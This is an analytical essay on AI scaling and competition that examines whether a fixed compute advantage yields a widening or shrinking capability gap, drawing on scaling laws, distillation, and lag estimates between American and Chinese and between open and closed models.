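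Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might reduce the difference. The finding that Transformers scale better seems reliable because it holds throughout that range, but the size of the advantage at the frontier is very uncertain.

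The study also ends in 2023, and a co-author confirms in the discussion under Byrnes's post that it did not cover reinforcement learning, methods for long inputs or newer optimisers. It measures loss, and a steeper fall in loss does not guarantee a steeper rise in benchmark scores or time horizons.

If recent recipes had kept raising the slope, newer model families would gain more from extra compute than older ones. The available measurements don't show this consistently. On benchmarks, Llama 3.1 has a flatter slope than its predecessors. Mertens and colleagues estimate slopes that rise from period to period, but by less than the margin of error. Those data contain few or no reasoning models, so they can't rule out a recent increase.

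AI companies could settle much of this with data they probably have. Davidson guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months, and he asks them to publish figures that would show how much it depends on scale. The most useful figures for the gap between two developers would be the savings from each new recipe at two or more levels of compute, including the reinforcement learning stage. If savings are consistently larger in the larger runs, and each new recipe adds to the effect, a fixed compute ratio would produce a widening gap.

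## The argument that a fixed compute ratio gives a shrinking gap

People often conflate two independent arguments for a shrinking gap. The first is that pretraining has diminishing returns, so a given compute ratio gives a smaller and smaller advantage, which would lower the slope. The second is that followers can reproduce a leader's capabilities with less compute, which would raise their offsets.

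### Diminishing returns in pretraining loss

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT make the argument from diminishing returns in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They model two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The follower spends $1,000 on every model it trains, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both developers, compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

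A formula based on DeepMind's Chinchilla results converts effective compute, C, into pretraining loss:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, so only the first term is avoidable. Both developers start 0.85 above that minimum. The gap between them peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader has 70 times the follower's compute. After ten years the leader has more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09, and after twenty years it is about 0.01. By then the leader has almost no avoidable loss left, so the gap can only shrink as the follower improves. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With a value of 0.057, from the 2020 paper led by Kaplan, the peak comes after about a decade.

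The case of a fixed ratio is simpler. If B trains with C and A with r times C, both using the same recipe, and K and α stand for the two constants in the first term, then

gap in loss = K · C^(−α) − K · (rC)^(−α) = K · C^(−α) · (1 − r^(−α))

The bracketed term depends only on the compute ratio, so it stays constant, while C^(−α) falls as B's compute grows. With α rounded to 0.15, the gap shrinks by 29% each time both developers increase their compute tenfold. In the MIT model, the gap rises at first only because the ratio grows, so with a fixed ratio it falls from the start. The table uses the MIT model's constants and a tenfold compute ratio.

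| B's compute | A's compute | B's avoidable loss | A's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^23 | 0.416 | 0.291 | 0.125 |
| 10^24 | 10^25 | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

Shared algorithmic progress also shrinks the gap in loss, because it has the same effect as giving both developers more compute. On the ECI, equal progress leaves the gap unchanged. Methods that work better at larger scale don't stop the gap in loss from shrinking in the long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that such methods act like faster growth in the leader's compute, but loss still has a floor.

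### Whether a smaller loss gap is a smaller capability gap

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't show that the models' capabilities converge. In every row of the table, A's avoidable loss is 70% of B's, and B would need ten times its compute to match A. The gap is therefore constant on a logarithmic scale of avoidable loss. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, which suggests that the logarithmic scale is the more relevant one.

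Fogelson and colleagues give a reason why a fixed compute ratio might produce a shrinking gap. Suppose an answer takes T tokens, one wrong token spoils it, and the model gets each token right independently of the others. With an avoidable loss of L per token, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT), so when errors are rare the error rate is about L times T. If the fixed compute ratio keeps model A's avoidable loss at about 70% of model B's, A's error rate is also about 70% of B's. When B improves from 10% errors to 1%, A improves from 7% to 0.7%. The gap in accuracy shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but B still makes over 40% more mistakes than A.

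Small differences in accuracy matter most on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which every step must succeed and the model never corrects a mistake. If p is the chance of success at each step, the number of steps the model can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without an error, and a model with 99.3% accuracy has the same chance on a task of about 99 steps. Cutting both error rates tenfold raises the accuracies to 99.9% and 99.93%, and the task lengths to about 690 and 990 steps. The difference in accuracy falls from 0.3 percentage points to 0.03, but the difference in task length grows from about 30 steps to 300, and the ratio of the two lengths stays at about 1.4.

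Sinha and colleagues also tested this with real models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then named one word per turn while the model kept a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers saw no sign of diminishing returns to size, though they had at most four sizes per family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

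The experiment also shows that the formula is too simple, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models did not. Training method can therefore affect performance on long tasks in ways that neither loss nor size would predict.

The simple theory also underestimates the effect. If errors fell in proportion to avoidable loss, ten times the compute would multiply a model's time horizon by 1.4. Whitfill and colleagues measured a factor of 2.8, which would require errors to fall about three times as steeply as loss on a logarithmic scale. Much of what larger models gain on METR's tasks seems not to show up in average loss.

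One reason could be that loss averages over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, a model that learns arithmetic and cuts its loss on those tokens by 2 lowers its average loss by only 0.002. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge this problem and are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They attribute convergence to all models approaching the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. A model that learns from its own attempts at a task no longer has that target, which may explain how o1 scored so far above GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss.

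They also defend loss more abstractly, by calculating how much human text an ideal observer must see to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts the text better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap, so it grows as the models converge. For the gaps in the table, it grows only from 21 tokens to 88, about the length of a short paragraph. A person would need more text than an ideal observer, but these models are still clearly distinguishable.

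### When convergence is the right description

For some purposes, the shrinking gap is the relevant one. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer eventually has little reason to pay for the larger model. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and keeps benefiting from more compute.

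Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute adds almost nothing to an engine's win rate against people, although stronger engines still beat weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves a leader little room to improve. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous capability if most of the harm becomes possible at a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A's lead offers little reassurance once B's model crosses that threshold.

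Fogelson and colleagues prove that scores with a ceiling converge even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. A score without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided its growth is reasonably smooth. With a fixed ratio, the same reasoning requires only that the score grow more slowly than log C. For example, a score proportional to the square root of log C would converge at a fixed ratio but not at a growing one.

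Even a slight flattening of the line relating ECI scores to log compute could therefore shrink the gap, if it continued. The data don't rule this out, and LLaMA 3.1's lower slope is weak evidence for it. Arena ratings, however, can bunch together simply because ordinary prompts don't bring out the differences between models.

The direct evidence in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* is also unclear. The paper compares the best overall score on MMLU-Pro with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use. The gap narrows sharply, but the price of running a model is a poor guide to the compute used to train it, and MMLU-Pro has a maximum score. When the researchers used parameter counts to roughly approximate training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow. They call this evidence inconclusive.

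### How cheaply followers match old capabilities

The argument that catching up takes less compute over time does not depend on diminishing returns. Its best-known support is a December 2025 estimate from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the compute needed to match an earlier capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year.

The method combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and sets thresholds 5 points apart on the index. For each threshold, it selects every model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it. A line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale plotted against release date, gives the yearly fall in the training compute required. The median fall across thresholds is 16-fold, so the required compute halves every 2.9 months.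 A weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgement, gives 57-fold.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about an eleventh as much. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Generating the extra tokens offsets some of the compute saved in training.

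Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. Many people believe that both developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later model that matches theirs with less compute mainly shows that their methods were inefficient. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference that nobody attributes to a week of algorithmic progress.

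The objection was mostly wrong about the overall result. When the analyst removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, though he still preferred the median and thought the method unreliable. The estimates for individual thresholds range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which supports his doubt about reliability. He nevertheless agreed that the older figure of threefold a year was too low for catch-up, and he expected a fall of about 13-fold the following year, fairly close to the analyst's forecast of 20-fold.

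The method also always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate. A model whose estimate is ten times too low therefore sets the trend, while an estimate that is ten times too high usually has no effect. A few underestimates in the database led an early version of the analysis to find a 200-fold yearly fall. As developers release more models, underestimates have more chances to set a record, which exaggerates the decline. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who considers this approach noisy for similar reasons, guesses that the fall is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is within that range. Catch-up is clearly fast, but 60-fold is probably too high.

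### Copying and distillation

Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that a result is possible and can often read how someone achieved it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1.

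But leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their methods and release their models' parameters. Copying also takes time, since even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works.

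Distillation more clearly helps followers, because a developer gains much from imitating other developers' models only if those models are stronger than its own. In the original technique, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so a rival collects the teacher's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The rival can also use the teacher to write worked solutions, grade the student's attempts or clean up other training data.

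The savings depend on the skill and on the size of the student. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Student | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

Distillation seems to save a hundredfold or more in pretraining compute on mathematics alone, but only severalfold on science. Epoch AI also considers Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so it explains at most this sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold compute disadvantage.

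Developers use distillation on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Interconnects estimates that the two heaviest users obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but doubts that distillation was crucial to these companies' abilities. By contrast, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) concludes that distillation substantially shortens development and lowers its cost.

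Reinforcement learning limits how much a follower can gain from imitating another model. The follower can't replace its model's own attempts with another model's answers, so it has to run that computation itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that the copied data mostly gives a model a good starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. If that stage keeps growing, distillation may save followers a smaller share of their compute in each generation.

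Even a large compute saving narrows the gap only once. Suppose A has ten times B's compute, and distillation has the same effect as quadrupling B's compute. The effective ratio falls to 2.5, and at 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap falls from 9 points to 3.6. If distillation is still worth a factor of four in the next generation, the gap stays at 3.6 points. It shrinks further only if that factor grows.

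### Cheap catch-up with a constant gap

The compute needed to match an old model can fall sharply without the follower gaining on the leader. The table assumes that A always has ten times B's compute, both multiply their compute by 4.5 each year, and both use the same algorithms, which become 16 times as efficient each year. The slope is 9 ECI points, and A's first model scores 130.

| Year | A's score | B's score | Gap | Compute needed to score 130 |
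|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 121 | 9 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 147 | 138 | 9 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 163 | 154 | 9 | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |

B passes A's original score after about six and a half months. After two years, a score of 130 takes less than half a percent of the compute that A first used. But A has used the same algorithms to move ahead, so the last column alone makes its advantage look nearly gone when it isn't. Open-weight models show a similar pattern. They were about four months behind closed models in 2026, which still left a gap that Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

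Followers can close the gap with less compute only if their efficiency improves faster than the leader's. If follower B's efficiency improved 16-fold a year and leader A's only sixfold, B would gain a factor of 2.7 each year and cancel a tenfold compute disadvantage in a little over two years. The published estimates aren't enough to tell whether followers are improving faster. The 16-fold figure measures the most efficient model from any developer, including the leaders' own small models, and the sixfold figure is uncertain enough to be consistent with it. Distillation could give followers such an advantage for a while, but it helps less as they approach the leader, because there is less left to learn from its models.

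## Gaps between Chinese and American models, and open and closed models, over time

Comparing American and Chinese models is the closest thing to a repeated test of these arguments, because both countries have released several generations of models. By Epoch AI's estimates, leading Chinese models have mostly used less training compute than leading American ones since 2023. Comparing open-weight and closed models involves much the same models, so it is not an independent test. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

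### Lags on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's reported seven-month lag for Chinese models is an average over every day since 2023. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the best American score was last at that level, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese developer raises the best Chinese score, and then it drops. It was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

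The lag has varied around this average. Going by the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's tables, Chinese developers took 14 months to overtake GPT-4, 4 months for o1-mini, 7 for o1, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 for o3 and 8 for GPT-5. The times fell sharply after GPT-4, but the last two are longer than the three before them. Most of these scores have margins of error of several points, so each time could be off by a few months.

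Open-weight models have followed a similar course. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, the averages were 4 months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The four-month figure uses a lenient criterion, under which an open model has caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If the open model must instead have a higher central estimate, the lag is six months. The estimate excludes DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, because it had no ECI score yet.

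Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results on narrower tests. In September 2026, open models were about 7 months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October they were 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities. These results are not directly comparable with the index, but they do not suggest that the lag has fallen below four months.

### Arena ratings

The longest Arena series comes from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. By March 2026, The Next Web (2026) reports, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The gap had shrunk from over 300 points to 39, which means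 voters would have preferred the American model at least 85% of the time in 2023 but only 56% in 2026.

Stanford HAI (2026) concludes that the gap between Chinese and American models has effectively closed. News reports often give the gap as 2.7%, which is 39 Arena points divided by 1,464. That percentage means little because the Arena scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The gap between open and closed models, by contrast, widened. Stanford HAI puts it at 0.5% (less than 10 points) in August 2024 and 3.3% (about 50 points) in March 2026. The investor Tunguz describes a similar pattern, in which open and closed models were about level for nearly a year after R1 and closed models pulled ahead again from the start of 2026.

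Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. It also took first place in Arena's test of front-end coding, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where some American models solved close to 90%. Its odds of solving one of those problems were about 14 times lower than theirs. The narrowing of Arena's gap up to early 2025 probably reflects real progress by Chinese developers, but the narrowing since then may have more to do with the limits of what voters can notice.

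Other reports of a shrinking gap have a related problem, which is that some of the narrowing is automatic if the underlying scores have a ceiling. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, July 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who estimated that the gap averaged 10–15% over the previous year and was 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at about 3% in October.

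### Government evaluations and long tasks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses some benchmarks that developers cannot see in advance. It combines benchmark results into a score, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 ± 28. This 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a typical task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

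Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber capabilities, the lag was four months. The drop in the overall lag from eight months to six may be partly due to the choice of tests. The earlier evaluation included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro solved 46% of problems and GPT-5.5 solved 79%, but the main results for GLM-5.2 exclude that domain.

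CAISI's scores also allow a rough comparison of how fast Chinese and American models have improved. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* puts R1 at about 150 points in January 2025 and concludes that the two countries have improved at similar rates, with China six to nine months behind. The best Chinese score rose by about 43 points a month from R1 to V4 Pro, while the American score rose by about 54 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. These figures suggest that the gap in points was widening, but the R1 score is approximate and the two periods differ.

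Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest evidence that open models' lag behind closed models is shrinking, though only for cyber capabilities. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. The 2026 figures come from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months uses different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again.

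There is no long series of METR time horizons for Chinese models. Ho and colleagues' conversion would turn an 8-point ECI gap into a horizon ratio of about 3.4, but this only restates the ECI result in other units. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a more direct idea of the gap on long tasks, using a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released American models had done so in six or seven. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 11 for the previous Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

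### The compute ratio was not fixed

The training compute ratio between leading American and Chinese models fell sharply in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 420 times the 5 × 10^22 used by Baichuan's first model, released that June. By November, the Chinese company 01.AI had trained Yi-34B with 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which cut the ratio to 34. The ECI gap to GPT-4 fell from 36 points to 9 in those five months. Some of the narrowing in the early Arena series therefore occurred because Chinese developers had begun to train much larger models.

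After 2023, the training compute ratio depends heavily on which American model one chooses. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet an estimated 3.3 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok 3 an estimated 3.5 × 10^26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 8 times R1's compute and Grok 3 about 88 times, yet Grok 3 scored slightly below R1. Six months later, GPT-5 led Alibaba's best Qwen3 model by about 4 points, with roughly 14 times the compute, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

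It is unclear whether the ratio of American to Chinese training compute rose or fell in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI's tables have no figures for the American models it competed with. If American training runs had kept growing 4.5-fold a year from GPT-4 onwards, the largest would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026, some 230 times V4 Pro's compute. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which implies that those models used at most about 10 times V4 Pro's compute. National estimates, such as AI Frontiers' 9 to 12 times, don't apply to individual models.

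Open and closed models were briefly trained with similar amounts of compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, used about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The two models' ECI scores were about a point apart, and the smallest gap Stanford HAI reports between open and closed models was in August 2024. Since then, most leading open models have come from Chinese developers using far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, and the gap has widened again, which is consistent with compute affecting capability.

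DeepSeek V3 used about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, yet SemiAnalysis gives it a composite score of 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis had found a far larger gap in the first generation it compared, with Llama 2 70B at 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. Better methods could evidently make up for a lot of compute, at least in a comparison with GPT-4o, which was already seven months old.

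### Three dated pairs

The table compares an American and a Chinese model from each of three periods. The ranges for the compute ratio combine Epoch AI's confidence grades. The ranges for the ECI gap combine the published intervals as if their errors were independent, which probably makes the ECI ranges too wide. The lag is how long before the Chinese model's release the first American model with a higher ECI score came out. The Arena column compares the countries' top-rated models, which are not always the two in the row.

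| Period | American and Chinese model | Compute ratio | ECI gap | Arena gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 and Yi-34B | 34 (3 to 440) | 8.6 points (3 to 17) | Over 300 points (May 2023) | 8 months |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 | 8 (0.6 to 110) | 2.3 points (−1 to 6) | About 0 (February) | 1 month |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | Unknown, perhaps below 17 | 7.1 points (0 to 15) | 39 points (March) | 6 months |

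The limit of 17 depends on two uncertain figures, Vladimir Nesov's guess that Opus 4.6 used less than 10^26 FLOP and Epoch AI's estimate that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The compute ratio changed over time, so the ECI gaps in the table don't show on their own whether the lead for a given compute advantage grew or shrank. A fairer comparison divides each gap by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which gives the lead per tenfold advantage in compute. That lead was 5.6 points in 2023, 2.5 in 2025 and, if the limit of 17 is right, at least 5.7 in 2026.

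These numbers don't rise or fall steadily. The first and last rows resemble a constant gap, with an unusually strong Chinese result between them. But the ranges are wide enough that the lead per tenfold compute advantage could have halved or doubled. The Arena column looks more like a shrinking gap. Changes in the compute ratio or the limits of ordinary prompts could plausibly explain this.

All three leads are smaller than expected from compute alone. At the average Llama slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the ratios in the table would give gaps of about 14, 8 and at most 11 points. Chinese developers may have gotten more capability from their compute, partly through distillation. Overestimates of American compute would produce the same pattern. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a third of the estimated compute, the lead in the middle row would rise from 2.5 to 5.3 points per tenfold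 compute advantage, close to the other two.

### Why the gaps do not isolate the effect of compute

Release dates have a large effect on the middle row. R1 came out one month after o1, which scored higher, and four months after o1-mini, which scored lower, so its lag is one month or four depending on which model one counts from. OpenAI first published results for o3 in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's table, but did not release the model until April 2025. Using o3's score instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would raise the gap in early 2025 from 2.3 points to 7.4, about the same as a year later. The version OpenAI had in December may have differed from the one it released, but much of the apparent Chinese catch-up could come from OpenAI's release schedule.

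Unreleased models still affect the measured gap in 2026. Anthropic did not make its Mythos Preview generally available, but CAISI tested it alongside GLM-5.2 on a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, so counting only generally available models would reduce the measured gap from 36 percentage points to 20. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap for this reason. This bias also changes over time, so if American developers hold back their best models for longer than before, public scores will show a shrinking gap even when the real one is constant.

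Tuning for public benchmarks can hide another part of the gap. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 by more on a private test than on a public one. It scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, but 42% to 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages. The gap on PortBench is almost five times as large even when measured in log-odds, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the difference. But the tests cover different skills, so GLM-5.2 might just be worse at rewriting programs than at fixing them.

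This may be why estimates of the current lag vary so much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, compared with CAISI's six. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself selected, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. After Kimi K3's release, Interconnects suggested that the lag had fallen from a much-debated 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The joint British and American tests point to a larger gap, but they cover only cyber capabilities.

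A stronger American model gives Chinese developers better answers to train on through distillation, so an American advance can also raise the next Chinese score. The lag could therefore stay near six or eight months even if compute alone would widen it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and names both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the lag grows, it will be hard to separate the effect of having fewer chips from the effect of losing access to American models' answers.
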